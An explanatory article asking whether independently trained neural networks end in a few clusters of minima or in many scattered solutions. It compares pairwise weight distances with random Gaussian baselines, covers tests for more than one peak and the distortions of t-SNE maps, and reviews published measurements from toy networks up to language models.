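# Do independently trained neural networks reach a few clusters of minima or a multitude of separate solutions?

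## What does it mean for trained networks to cluster?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. Repeating the training from new random weights produces a network that performs about as well but has different final weights. The final weights from many such runs might fall into a few groups, or those from each run might be about as far from all the others as random vectors of the same size would be from one another.

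### Weights, loss and minima

A network's weight vector is the list of all its weights in a fixed order. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, d weights fix a point in a space of d dimensions, which researchers call weight space. Occasionally d is small. Gamst and Walker (2017), in *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, used a toy network with 136 weights. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, used a network for reading handwritten digits that had 819,557, and van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained language models with up to 410 million.

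Each weight vector has a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on average over the training data. Plotting the loss as a height above each point of weight space gives the loss landscape, which the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes as "a high-dimensional surface, with hills and valleys". A minimum is a point from which no small step leads downhill. It is a global minimum if no other point is lower, and otherwise a local one.

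Gradient training searches for low loss using only local information. It repeatedly computes the gradient at the current point, which gives the direction of steepest ascent, and takes a small step the opposite way. The common version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the gradient at each step from a small batch of examples rather than the whole data set, so its path is noisy.

It is doubtful that training ends at a minimum in the strict sense. Lipton's networks reached zero error by the hundredth pass through the data, but their weights kept moving through a flat region of the loss surface for the next hundred passes. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) constructed large, many-dimensional regions around a trained network in which the outputs on a given data set stay constant or nearly so. In one small example, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far along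 the directions of such a region as along random ones before the outputs changed by a set amount. In practice, then, a "solution" is the point where someone stopped training, and two runs end at "the same minimum" only within some tolerance.

### What differs between runs

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) defines independent runs as runs that share the same data, architecture, optimisation method and settings, and differ only in the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The seed determines the starting weights, the order in which the examples arrive, and any random alterations of the examples. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) notes that the starting weights often come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with a spread that depends on how many inputs a unit has. It also notes that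 some graphics-processor routines give very slightly different results each time they run, even with the same seed.

The PolyPythias models are a recent example at larger scale. Van der Wal and colleagues assembled ten runs at each of five model sizes, all with the same settings and training text but different starting weights and differently composed batches.

Runs like these usually end up about equally good. The question depends on this, since it would be no surprise to find good and bad networks in different places. Jordan trained one image classifier 60,000 times. At the longest training duration, accuracy on the test images had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points, and nearly all of that came from the limited number of test images, not from real differences in quality. But van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the fifty PolyPythias runs, both at the largest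 size and with sudden spikes in their loss during training.

### Distance and overlap

Papers often use two measures of how close two weight vectors are. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. The overlap, or cosine similarity, compares only the vectors' directions. It is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths.

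The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5. Its distance from (4, 3) is √2, or about 1.4, and their overlap is 24/25, or 0.96. Its distance from (6, 8) is 5, but their overlap is exactly 1 because (6, 8) points in the same direction and is twice as long. The vector (−4, 3) is at right angles to (3, 4), so their overlap is 0, and the distance between them is about 7.1.

The difference matters for real networks. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks both with stochastic gradient descent and with a quasi-Newton method, which also uses the curvature of the landscape. Each method gave 48 solutions per network. The two sets separated clearly in a two-dimensional projection sensitive to distance from the centre, but not in an ordinary linear projection. The quasi-Newton solutions lay further out in no preferred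 direction, forming a larger shell around much the same centre.

### Three senses of "cluster"

In the most literal sense, a cluster is a group of solutions whose weights are closer to one another than to those of other solutions.

In a second sense, two solutions belong to the same cluster if a path through weight space connects them and the loss stays below a chosen level all along it, however long or winding the path. A stricter version requires the path to be a straight line. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss basin" in this strict sense, and measures the barrier between two networks as the largest amount by which the loss along the line exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at its ends.

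The third sense compares what the networks compute rather than their weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) divides such comparisons into functional ones, which look at outputs, and representational ones, which look at unit activity inside the networks on the same inputs. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) makes a functional comparison by measuring the fraction of examples on which two classifiers predict different labels. The two kinds of comparison can give different results. Klabunde and colleagues point out that similar outputs can come from quite dissimilar representations, although different outputs imply different representations at some layer unless the final layer alone explains the difference.

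The field's vocabulary does little to distinguish these senses. Fort and colleagues call a distinct function a "mode", a word that suggests a peak or basin. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) defines a "similarity between weights" but computes it entirely from outputs.

A hypothetical network with two weights, a and b, illustrates how the senses of clustering differ. It multiplies its input x by a and the result by b, so its output is abx. Its task is to return x unchanged, and its loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. Three solutions with zero loss are P = (1, 1), Q = (4, 0.25) and R = (−1, −1).

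| Pair | Distance in weights | Same low-loss region? | Same outputs? | Value inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 3.09 | Yes, along the curve ab = 1 | Yes | x against 4x |
| P and R | 2.83 | No | Yes | x against −x |

P is nearer to R than to Q, but any path from P to R must cross a line where one of the weights is zero and the loss is 1. A curved path of zero loss joins P and Q. On the straight line between them, the loss rises to about 0.32 at the halfway point, so under the strict version of the second sense even P and Q are in different basins. All three compute the same function, but whether their inner values count as the same depends on whether the chosen measure ignores scale and sign.

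Measures of similarity can also disagree in larger networks. Kwok and colleagues used small disturbances to make pairs of training runs diverge. Weight distance and loss barrier rose together in image classifiers trained from scratch, but showed little or no correlation in pretrained language models fine-tuned on a specific task. Fort and colleagues followed a curved low-loss path between two independently trained image classifiers and found that accuracy stayed nearly constant while predictions on individual images changed.

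In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) searched for a version of a trained image classifier whose internal representations were as different as possible from the original's. They moved its 22 million weights in small steps along directions that barely affect its outputs, correcting any drift along the way. The weights changed by only 1.3% in norm, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell by less than 1%. But the representations ended up less similar to the original's than those of seven other trained models were, and less similar even than those of an untrained network. Ordinary training shouldn't be expected to produce such a pair, since finding it took a deliberate search, but the result shows that similarity of representations can't be inferred from distance in weights.

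Networks can also have similar representations but very different weights. Huang and colleagues compared a small network trained on a memory task with ten independently trained copies. The copies were close to the original in representation, but further from it in weights than the networks the researchers had deliberately steered away from it.

### The rival pictures

Ten training runs give 45 pairs of networks, and a hundred give 4,950. The competing accounts of the loss landscape predict different shapes for the histogram of pairwise distances.

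The simplest account is that there is only one minimum. Lipton asks whether the problem is convex once random starting weights have broken the symmetry between interchangeable units. If it is, every run approaches the same minimum and all distances between runs are near zero, with a little spread because training stops early. Lipton's runs ended far apart, even when they started from identical weights and only the data order changed.

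If trained networks fall into a few clusters, the histogram of pairwise distances has two or more peaks. Pairs from the same cluster form a peak at short distance, and pairs from different clusters form the rest. The share of pairs in the short-distance peak also helps indicate the number of clusters. With four equally likely clusters, it is about a quarter. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) reports a similar pattern in loss rather than distance. When networks with a single hidden layer were trained to imitate another network of the same width, their final losses bunched tightly at a handful of discrete levels, each corresponding to a family of minima. This supports the few-clusters account only indirectly, because two networks at the same level may still be far apart in weights.

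Several peaks in a histogram of pairwise distances do not prove that solutions cluster. Suppose solutions sit on two shells around a common centre, as in Yu and Morozov's comparison, with radii 1 and 2, and every solution lies at right angles to every other as seen from the centre. Two inner solutions are then 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer one 2.24, and two outer ones 2.83. The pooled histogram has three peaks, but the outer solutions are nearer to the inner ones than to each other, so they do not form a cluster. Mixing runs with different settings can produce this pattern, which is one reason to vary only the seed.

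If training reaches a multitude of scattered solutions, the distances between pairs of runs should form a single narrow peak far from zero, with all pairs about equally far apart. Random Gaussian vectors in a high-dimensional space follow this pattern, which makes them the natural baseline. Gamst and Walker found the same pattern in a toy network. They trained it 320,000 times, chose a standard ordering and scaling of the units for each trained network, and compared a million random pairs. No pair was closer than about 4, and most were between 6 and 8 apart. Standardising matters because of permutation symmetry. Reordering the hidden units changes the weight vector but not the function, so copies of one solution can look like different solutions.

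In the fourth account, the solutions belong to one connected region rather than each lying at the bottom of its own valley. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) reports paths between image classifiers trained from different starting weights along which the loss hardly rose. If all solutions do belong to one region, the histogram of distances between them could take almost any shape. Runs that stop all over a vast region would give a narrow peak at a large distance, just as many separate, scattered solutions would, and runs that enter the region at a few favoured places would give several peaks. Testing whether solutions are connected therefore requires measuring the loss along paths between them, as well as the distances.

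Any such histogram also weights solutions by how often training reaches them, so a minimum that no run reaches does not appear in it.

The scattered picture is often called a "dense multitude" of minima, where "dense" means only that comparable solutions are very numerous. In topology, a set is dense if every neighbourhood, however small, contains a member of it, as the fractions are dense among the real numbers. Good weight vectors need not be dense in that sense, since most random settings of the weights compute nothing useful. Statistical physicists also use "dense" to mean that a great many solutions lie right beside one another. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes rare clusters of solutions that are "extremely dense at their core" in the binary perceptron, a one-layer network whose weights can take only two values. Runs that ended in the core of one such cluster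 would add short distances to the histogram, whereas a scattered multitude would add none.

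## What distances would random Gaussian vectors show?

The Gaussian baseline is the set of distances between random vectors with the same number of components and the same scale as the network's weight vector. A narrow peak in the histogram of distances means little without this baseline, which shows where the peak would fall by chance and how narrow it would be.

### Two random vectors

Suppose x and y are vectors whose d components are all drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The difference between x and y in any one component is also Gaussian, with mean zero and variance 2s², because the variances of independent quantities add. The squared difference therefore has mean 2s². Its variance is 8s⁴, because the square of a Gaussian quantity with mean zero and variance v has variance 2v².

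The squared distance between x and y is the sum of d such squares. It has mean 2ds² and variance 8ds⁴, so its standard deviation is 2s²√(2d). The mean grows as d but the standard deviation only as √d, so the standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean as the dimension rises.

The distance is close to the square root of the mean squared distance, s√(2d). Taking the square root divides a small scatter by about twice the root, so the squared distance's scatter of 2s²√(2d) becomes 2s²√(2d) / (2s√(2d)) = s. The distance therefore varies by about s whatever the number of dimensions, and its relative width is about 1/√(2d).

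The overlap is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product has mean zero and standard deviation s²√d, and the product of the lengths is close to ds², so the overlap has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. When d is large, two random vectors are therefore almost at right angles. This agrees with the distance between them, because by Pythagoras two perpendicular vectors of length s√d are s√(2d) apart, or about 1.41 times the length of either.

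| Components d | Typical distance, in units of s | Relative width of the peak | Standard deviation of the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 52% | 0.71 |
| 136 | 16.5 | 6.1% | 0.086 |
| 819,557 | 1,280 | 0.08% | 0.0011 |
| 410 million | 28,600 | 0.0035% | 0.00005 |

The middle rows use the dimensions of Gamst and Walker's toy network and Lipton's digit classifier, and the last row uses that of the largest PolyPythias models. Two random points on a sheet of paper may be close together or far apart, but in Lipton's weight space nearly all random pairs would be the same distance apart to within 0.2%.

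Unusually close pairs are rare as well. Among a million independent pairs in 136 dimensions, the closest would be about 28% closer than a typical pair, and in 819,557 dimensions about 0.4% closer. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) proved more generally, in *How high is 'high'?*, that n independent vectors are all nearly at right angles to one another once the dimension is much larger than the logarithm of n. Here "dimension" means the total variance divided by the variance in the most variable direction. The result also holds for non-Gaussian components if extreme values are about as rare as in a Gaussian. Since the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14, no realistic number of training runs would produce solutions that are close together by chance in the weight space of a large network.

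### Matching the baseline to a network

The calculation so far uses the same s for every weight, but the layers of a real network differ in scale. A single s can reproduce the average distance and still give a peak that is far too narrow.

If component i has its own standard deviation s_i, the mean squared distance becomes 2Σs_i² and its variance 8Σs_i⁴. The formulas for the relative width and the overlap keep their form, with d replaced by an effective dimension:

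D = (Σs_i²)² / Σs_i⁴

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) uses the same ratio as one of two measures of "effective rank". The ratio equals the number of components when all the variances are equal, and can be much smaller otherwise. If a network has 100,000 weights of standard deviation 0.02 in one layer and 1,000 weights of standard deviation 0.2 in another, each layer contributes half of the total variance, but D is only about 3,960. The peak then has a relative width of 1.1%, five times the width calculated by setting D to the raw count of 101,000 weights. Someone who used the raw count might mistake the extra width for a sign of structure.

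If weights vary together from run to run, the s_i² in the formula should be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its independent directions. *High Dimensional Statistical Analysis and its Application to ALMA Map* (2022), a paper on radio-telescope data, states the requirement for concentration as a "sphericity condition", which is that 1/D must go to zero as the number of components grows. A network with a billion weights whose runs differed along only ten directions would fail this condition, and its distances would scatter widely. Fifty runs are too few to estimate a million-by-million covariance matrix, but D can be estimated from the width of the peak in the histogram of distances. A relative width of 1% corresponds to D = 5,000 if nothing else widens the peak.

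If a Gaussian baseline takes each weight's variance from the runs themselves, its average squared distance will match the measured one even if the runs fall into five tight groups. This is because, for any set of vectors, the average squared distance over all pairs is exactly twice the sum of the components' sample variances. With such a baseline, only the shape of the distance histogram can differ.

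The position of the peak becomes informative if the scale is set layer by layer from the size of the weights within each network. For two vectors of equal length L, the squared distance is 2L² times one minus the overlap, so a squared distance 5% below the baseline means an overlap of 0.05. Such a shortfall shows that the runs have something in common, but not necessarily that they form a cluster. Some networks contain scaling factors that start at 1 in every run and stay near it, and these alone reduce the distance between every pair by the same amount. Subtracting the average weight vector before computing overlaps removes this common part.

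### Other baselines

Trained weights may have a few very large values or a lopsided distribution, which a Gaussian can't reproduce. One alternative is to shuffle each network's trained weights within each layer. The shuffled vectors contain the same values as the originals, so they have the same lengths. If the real networks are closer together than the shuffled ones, similar values must be turning up at the same positions in different runs, because the distribution of values is the same in both cases.

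A different shuffle randomly reassigns each weight's fifty trained values among the fifty runs, separately for each weight. This preserves every weight's mean and variance, as well as the average squared distance between runs, but it breaks up any group of runs that resembled one another across many weights. If a second peak in the distances disappears under this shuffle, it came from similarities across many weights and can't be explained by the distributions of individual weights.

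The distances between starting weights serve as a baseline for what training adds. Because the starting weights are random, these distances already form a narrow peak far from zero. *The distance between the weights of the neural network is meaningful* (2021) describes training one network 1,000 times and mapping the weights with multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve distances. The starting and final weights were both spread evenly over a sphere, so the final spread could be left over from the start. Networks compared after alignment need a separate baseline, because matching up the units of two random networks also brings them closer together.

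In an early use of a random baseline, Berg's *New Algorithm to Investigate Neural Networks* compared the distances between twenty minima of a 31-weight network for detecting top quarks with the distances between random vectors. The random components were uniform over the whole range that the search allowed, from −10 to 10. After rescaling, the minima were 0.361 apart on average and the random vectors 0.406. Berg called these averages close, but they differ by about four times the error bar of 0.011, which Berg based on the twenty independent solutions rather than the 190 pairs. The difference could mean that the minima have something in common, or only that their weights fill the allowed range less evenly than the random ones. A baseline scaled to the weights themselves would have distinguished these explanations.

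### What clusters would add

Fifty runs give 1,225 pairs. If the runs fall into five groups of ten, each group contains 45 pairs, so 225 pairs (18%) are within a group and the other 1,000 are between groups. The within-group share is below 20% because a run cannot pair with itself.

The gap between distances within a group and distances between groups depends on how much the members of a group share. Suppose each weight vector is the sum of a random centre shared by its group and a random part of its own, and let f be the centre's share of the total variance. Runs in the same group then have an overlap near f, and runs in different groups an overlap near 0. The distance within a group is √(1 − f) times the distance between groups. With f = 0.19, for example, the 225 same-group pairs are 10% closer than the rest.

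Five groups still produce only two peaks, unless some groups are nearer to each other than others. In *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation*, Ackerman, Adolfsson and Brownstein (2016) propose testing data for clusters using the histogram of distances, but warn against reading each peak as a cluster. The shorter-distance peak can also be the larger one. If 46 of the 50 runs formed one group and the other four belonged to no group, that peak would contain 1,035 pairs (84%).

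Very small groups are easy to miss in a histogram of pairwise distances. If 50 runs ended in 25 close pairs, only 25 of the 1,225 distances, or 2%, would fall at the short end, even though every run ended close to another.

### Why a narrow peak is ordinary

*The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2008) describes the geometry behind the Gaussian baseline. It recounts a 2005 theorem that, under mild conditions, a fixed number of data points come to form a regular simplex as the dimension grows. A regular simplex is a set of points that are all equally far apart, such as the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. So if ten training runs turn out to be equidistant, the same would be true of ten draws from almost any spread-out distribution in a space that large.

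A match with the baseline also doesn't establish that the solutions have a Gaussian distribution. Vectors whose components are all either +s or −s, with random signs, occupy only the corners of a cube, yet they have the same typical distance as Gaussian vectors. The peak in their distances is narrower by a factor of 1.41, which would be hard to see in a large network. A distribution is spherically symmetric if it looks the same in every direction, as a Gaussian with equal variances does. *Exact distribution-free tests of spherical symmetry applicable to high dimensional data* (2024) states formally that in high dimensions, under the sphericity condition, a test of this property that uses only pairwise distances or inner products detects violations hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

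High dimension can make other ordinary arrangements look remarkable. Gamst and Walker built a perfect solution for their toy network by hand and found it about 10 away from the trained solutions, most of which were 6 to 8 from one another. The trained solutions all lay to one side of the perfect one, with an overlap (the cosine of the angle) of at least about 0.6 between any two directions towards them. Gamst and Walker point out that random Gaussian points show the same pattern. In high dimension such points are nearly equidistant, and any three equidistant points form an equilateral triangle, so from one corner the other two lie 60 degrees apart, an overlap of 0.5. A triangle with sides of 10, 10 and 7 has an overlap of about 0.75 at the corner between the two longer sides. The same geometry places the other solutions to one side of each trained solution too.

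The concentration of distances that makes a narrow peak unremarkable also makes small separations easier to detect in the histogram. Sansford and colleagues model each data point as an underlying position plus noise, and show that in high dimension the squared distance between two points is close to the squared distance between their positions plus a constant. Small separations can be seen when the noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. In their demonstration, 1,000 points drawn from a closed loop look like a shapeless cloud in 3 dimensions, but the loop is visible by 20.

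Suppose networks fall into groups, and pairs within a group are 10% closer than other pairs. In 136 dimensions, that difference is only about 1.6 times the width of a peak, so the two peaks merge into a single lopsided one. In 819,557 dimensions, it is 128 widths, and the histogram shows two narrow peaks with a wide gap between them. To put the peaks four widths apart, members of a group would have to share about 43% of their variance in the smaller space, but only about 0.6% in the larger one, if the effective dimension is as large as the number of weights.

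Because of this sensitivity, a single peak in a large network rules out a few sizeable groups unless the members of each group share very little. A second peak, however, may reflect a trivial difference. If the members of each group share 0.6% of their variance, they are only 0.3% closer to one another than to outsiders, and few people would describe a landscape with that structure as having five valleys. Any claim that the distances differ should therefore state by how much.

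### A fair test

A comparison of trained networks with the baseline can go wrong at several points, and the order of the steps matters.

1. Vary only the seed. Set aside failed runs by a rule chosen in advance, such as a limit on the final loss.
2. Plot the lengths of the weight vectors before the distances. If the runs have two typical lengths, like the solutions on two shells, use overlaps instead.
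3. Build the baseline layer by layer. Draw as many random vectors as there are runs, compute all their pairwise distances, and repeat the whole procedure many times.
4. Compare the position, width and shape of the measured histogram with those of the simulated ones, and report the differences as percentages of the typical distance.
5. Find each run's nearest neighbour. In the baseline, a run's closest companion among 49 others is only about two peak widths nearer than average, which is 12% in 136 dimensions and 0.16% in 819,557. Close pairs and trios stand out here even when they are too few to make a peak.
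6. Apply a formal test for more than one peak, and calibrate it on the simulated sets from step 3.
7. If a second peak appears, sort the runs into groups and check that the groups predict which pairs are close in a fresh batch of runs.

The usual choice for the sixth step is the dip test. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) explain in *Z-Dip* that it measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the closest distribution with a single peak. A large gap is evidence against a single peak. But the gap expected by chance shrinks as the sample grows, and in very large samples slight irregularities are enough for the test to reject a single peak. This matters here because 500 runs already give 124,750 distances.

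The distances also violate the test's assumption of independent data, because each run appears in many pairs. Under the Gaussian baseline, two squared distances that share a run have a correlation of one quarter. Standard significance tables treat the 1,225 distances as independent observations, although they come from only fifty runs. Simulating complete sets of fifty vectors reproduces this dependence.

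Silverman's test, a common alternative to the dip test, smooths the histogram and measures how much smoothing it takes to leave only one peak. Ackerman and colleagues compared the two tests on the distances within 17,000 simulated data sets. Both detected genuine groups almost every time, but they handled outliers differently. When a single Gaussian cloud had one to three outliers, Silverman's test detected several peaks in at least 96% of cases, and the dip test did so in at most 8%. A single failed training run could therefore change the result of Silverman's test.

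These tests may also miss groups that exist. *Sparse clusterability* (Laborde, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) applied them to five biomedical data sets with known groups. One contained the activity of about 20,000 genes in 801 tumours of five types. Its histogram of distances looked single-peaked and neither test detected more than one peak, although Silverman's test did find several along the first principal component, the direction in which the tumours varied most. Distances worked well in the paper's simulations, but the simulated groups were two-dimensional patterns projected into larger spaces, so their effective dimension stayed very low. Neither result transfers directly to neural networks, but together they are a good reason to examine principal components as well as distances, and to add artificial groups to the simulated vectors to check what the chosen test can detect.

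Two refinements help when groups are few or faint. *Denoised MDS-UPDRS part-III scores yield new patterns of progression heterogeneity*, a study of 386 people with Parkinson's disease, applies the dip test separately to each point's distances to all the others and corrects for the number of tests. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) describes a "dip hunting" procedure that splits the data in two. It finds the direction that best divides one half into two groups, then tests whether the other half has more than one peak along that direction. The split matters because a search through a high-dimensional space can almost always find a direction that appears to separate the points it used.

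### Maps that show groups where there are none

Researchers often look for clusters in a two-dimensional map, most commonly one made with t-SNE. For each point, t-SNE turns the distances to the other points into probabilities that they are its neighbours. It adjusts the distance scale separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same number of neighbours. Then it arranges the points on a plane so that a similar calculation there gives similar probabilities.

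This procedure discards how close the points are to equidistant, which is the information that matters most for trained networks. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses the fact that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the possible maps unchanged. For example, adding a huge constant to all the squared distances in a dataset of five well-separated groups makes the points almost perfectly equidistant, yet t-SNE can still draw exactly the same five clusters. Any map t-SNE can produce, including one with perfect clusters, can therefore come from points arbitrarily close to equidistant.

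Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and produced very different maps by changing the squared distances by no more than 1%. UMAP, another popular mapping method, was similarly unstable on the same data. The researchers chose the changes deliberately, so this doesn't mean that random vectors usually look clustered. But the squared distances between random vectors in Lipton's weight space would vary by only about 0.16%, and differences that small can determine the whole map. An island on the map could be a real group whose members are a fraction of a percent closer together than other pairs, but the map wouldn't show how small that difference is.

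A t-SNE map can also hide outliers and clusters. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show any point as extremely remote, so a failed run far from all the others may appear among them. They also mapped 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and the two groups were clear until they added one point at the overall mean. Adding the average of all runs to a map of neural networks for reference could easily have a similar effect. In the Gaussian baseline, the average is about 29% closer to every run than the runs are to one another, which makes it the nearest neighbour of every run.

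Linear maps made with principal components are safer but show very little. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) gives conditions under which the data vary almost equally along all the components. Fifty runs give 49 components, so a map of the first two shows about 4% of the variation. Five groups with distinct centres would make the variance along four components larger than along the rest, and a plot of the variance along every component would show this more reliably than the map.

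A map may also separate runs by vector length alone, as it did with the two shells of solutions that Yu and Morozov call "distinct clusters". They replaced the longer-trained quasi-Newton solutions with ones stopped early, which made the lengths more alike in two of the four networks, and there the separation nearly disappeared. It persisted in the other two, where the lengths had not become more alike.

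A plot of the full distance matrix, with a shade for each pair, is a better picture than a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues altered a data set of 2,638 blood cells so that its groups were much weaker but its t-SNE map looked almost the same. The matrix plot clearly showed the difference. For fifty training runs, such a plot has only 50 rows and 50 columns, and a matrix simulated from the baseline can be plotted beside it on the same colour scale.

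## What distances have been measured between trained networks?

Researchers have compared the weights of independently trained networks ranging from 31 weights to several billion. Nearly all found that the networks were far apart and at similar distances from one another. Few compared these distances with those between random vectors of the right size, although the published figures often make this comparison possible.

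### Twenty minima of a 31-weight network

Berg studied a network for detecting top quarks, with four inputs, five hidden units and one output. He explored its weights with a random walk that changed one weight at a time, kept every weight between −10 and 10, and let the error rise as well as fall. After 100,000 steps, he picked the twenty lowest points that were separated by stretches where the error exceeded 0.4, and ran a simple downhill search from each.

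Berg's average distance is 0.361 between minima and 0.406 between uniform random vectors, where distance is the root-mean-square difference per weight as a fraction of the allowed range. The minima are therefore 11% closer together than the random vectors. Weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 have a standard deviation of 5.8. If the weights at the minima were random but had a standard deviation of about 5.1, their smaller spread alone would explain the difference.

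A cluster could also produce the same average. The average would be 0.361 if seven of the twenty minima were identical, so that 21 of the 190 pairs were at zero distance, and all the other pairs were as far apart as random vectors. Berg's error bar makes this very unlikely. Berg calculated it by dividing the estimated variance by 19 and taking the square root, so an error of 0.011 implies that the distances had a standard deviation of about 0.048, or 13% of their average. The figure for the Gaussian baseline in 31 dimensions is almost the same, 12.7%. With seven identical minima, it would have been over 30%.

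Berg's minima therefore look much like random vectors, but we can learn little about training from them because the distances between them came mainly from the random walk. The downhill search moved each point by only 0.025 on average, about a fourteenth of the typical distance between minima.

### A million pairs in 136 dimensions

Gamst and Walker also used a tiny network, but they trained it 320,000 times with gradient methods. The network has one input, one output and five hidden layers of five units each. They trained it to reproduce a jagged curve generated by a hand-built network of the same shape. Each run took 50,000 steps, and every step used all 320 data points. Half of the runs used gradient descent with momentum, and the other half used Adadelta, which adapts the step size for each weight.

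Nearly all the runs learned a similar smoothed version of the curve, without the jagged part. In these networks, reordering the units within a layer doesn't change the output, and neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. To remove these differences, Gamst and Walker rescaled each network to make its weight vector as short as possible, then sorted the units in each layer by the size of their weights. They found no duplicates. The distances between networks were mostly 6 to 8, with a minimum of about 4, and were similar for both training methods.

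Gamst and Walker mention Gaussian points only in a remark and do not compute a baseline. In 136 dimensions, the distances between Gaussian points should have a standard deviation of about 6.1% of their mean. With a mean of 7, about 98% of the distances would fall between 6 and 8, which is consistent with most of the measured distances.

The fit is worse for the closest pairs. Among a million Gaussian pairs with an average distance of 7, the closest would be about 5 apart, not 4. An effective dimension of about 50 would account for the difference. The peak would then be nearly 10% wide, and most pairs (about 85%) would still be between 6 and 8. Such a low effective dimension is plausible because the rescaling alone removes 25 directions in which the networks could have varied, one for each hidden unit, and the remaining weights probably don't all have the same variance. But loose groups of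 similar runs could produce the same excess of close pairs, and the smallest distance in a histogram can't distinguish the two explanations.

The data rule out a few tight clusters. If the runs had fallen into five equal groups of nearly identical networks, about 200,000 of the million sampled pairs would have been close together. The sample could have missed small groups, though. Each training method produced 160,000 networks, which form 12.8 billion possible pairs, and a million is less than 0.01% of those. The closest two networks overall may well be less than 4 apart.

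### Image classifiers

Lipton trained a convolutional digit classifier five times from different random starting weights and reports that the solutions were all "roughly the same euclidean distance" from one another. They were also about equally far from the origin. The same held for runs that shared their starting weights.

Lipton published neither the distances nor a random baseline, so it is unclear how close to equidistant the solutions were. In 819,557 dimensions, the Gaussian peak has a relative width of only 0.08%. A pair 5% closer than the others would still count as roughly equidistant, but it would lie about 60 widths from the centre of the peak. Five runs are also too few to rule out clustering if there are more than a few clusters. With four clusters or fewer, at least two runs must share one, but with ten equally likely clusters, there is a 30% chance that all five runs end in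 different ones.

*The distance between the weights of the neural network is meaningful* uses a much larger sample of 1,000 runs of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The points in its maps lay on a sphere before and after training. The average radius was 1.28 before training (standard deviation 0.007) and 1.34 after (standard deviation 0.12).

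Equidistant runs could produce such a sphere. A thousand points can't all be equidistant in three dimensions, so any map of them must distort the distances. The arrangement with the smallest total squared error spreads them evenly over a sphere. The map is therefore consistent with many separate solutions and shows no sign of a few large clusters. But the scatter in radius grew from 0.5% for the starting weights to 9% for the trained networks, so the trained networks were arranged less regularly. Their weight vectors may have varied more in length, or some networks may have been more alike than others.

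The paper does not compare the map with a map of random vectors. It also concludes that all the weight vectors training can reach are equally likely. An even-looking map of 1,000 runs can't establish this, because the runs sample only a tiny part of weight space.

Fort and colleagues measured the overlap between weight vectors instead of the distance. Unlike distance, overlap doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, which grow during training. They used two CIFAR-10 classifiers, a small convolutional network with 64% test accuracy and a deeper one, ResNet20, with 90%. In both cases, solutions from different starting weights were "essentially orthogonal", meaning their overlap was close to zero. Successive snapshots from a single run were largely similar.

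Overlaps near zero are consistent with the Gaussian baseline, but Fort and colleagues did not calculate how far from zero an overlap would typically fall by chance. An overlap of 0.02 is hard to distinguish from zero on a plot that runs from 0 to 1, but in a large network it could be many times the chance level.

Yu and Morozov measured how far solutions lay from a common centre, not from one another. Their networks had tens of thousands of weights, and for each optimiser they kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss from 75 random starts. The shells of solutions they found had no preferred direction. Scattered solutions would produce this pattern, but so could small groups, because they need not shift the overall average in any direction.

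### Language models

Recent measurements include much larger networks but very few runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.0004 between two language models that have about a billion weights each and different pretraining seeds, compared with 0.110 for a rerun with the same seed.

If all billion weights were independent and had the same variance, chance overlaps would have a standard deviation of about 0.00003, and the measured overlap of 0.0004 would be about thirteen times that. But the effective dimension of a language model may be far below its number of weights, and if it were about six million, chance alone would commonly produce an overlap of 0.0004. One pair of networks is not enough to tell whether the overlap is due to chance. Either way, it brings the two networks only 0.02% closer together than if they were at right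 angles.

The PolyPythias suite would allow a better test, because it has ten runs, and therefore 45 pairs, at each model size. Van der Wal and colleagues used it mainly to study task performance, internal representations and how the weights changed during training. The suite also contains variants labelled "weight-seed". Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the three weight-seed models with 160 million weights have the same starting weights and data order as the original model. Treating them as independent runs would make the solutions look more alike than they are.

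*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next token differ between language models trained with different seeds. During training, the models' predictions converged sharply, then diverged, then slowly converged again, although the smaller models never reached this last phase. Similar predictions are poor evidence about how far apart the models' weights are.

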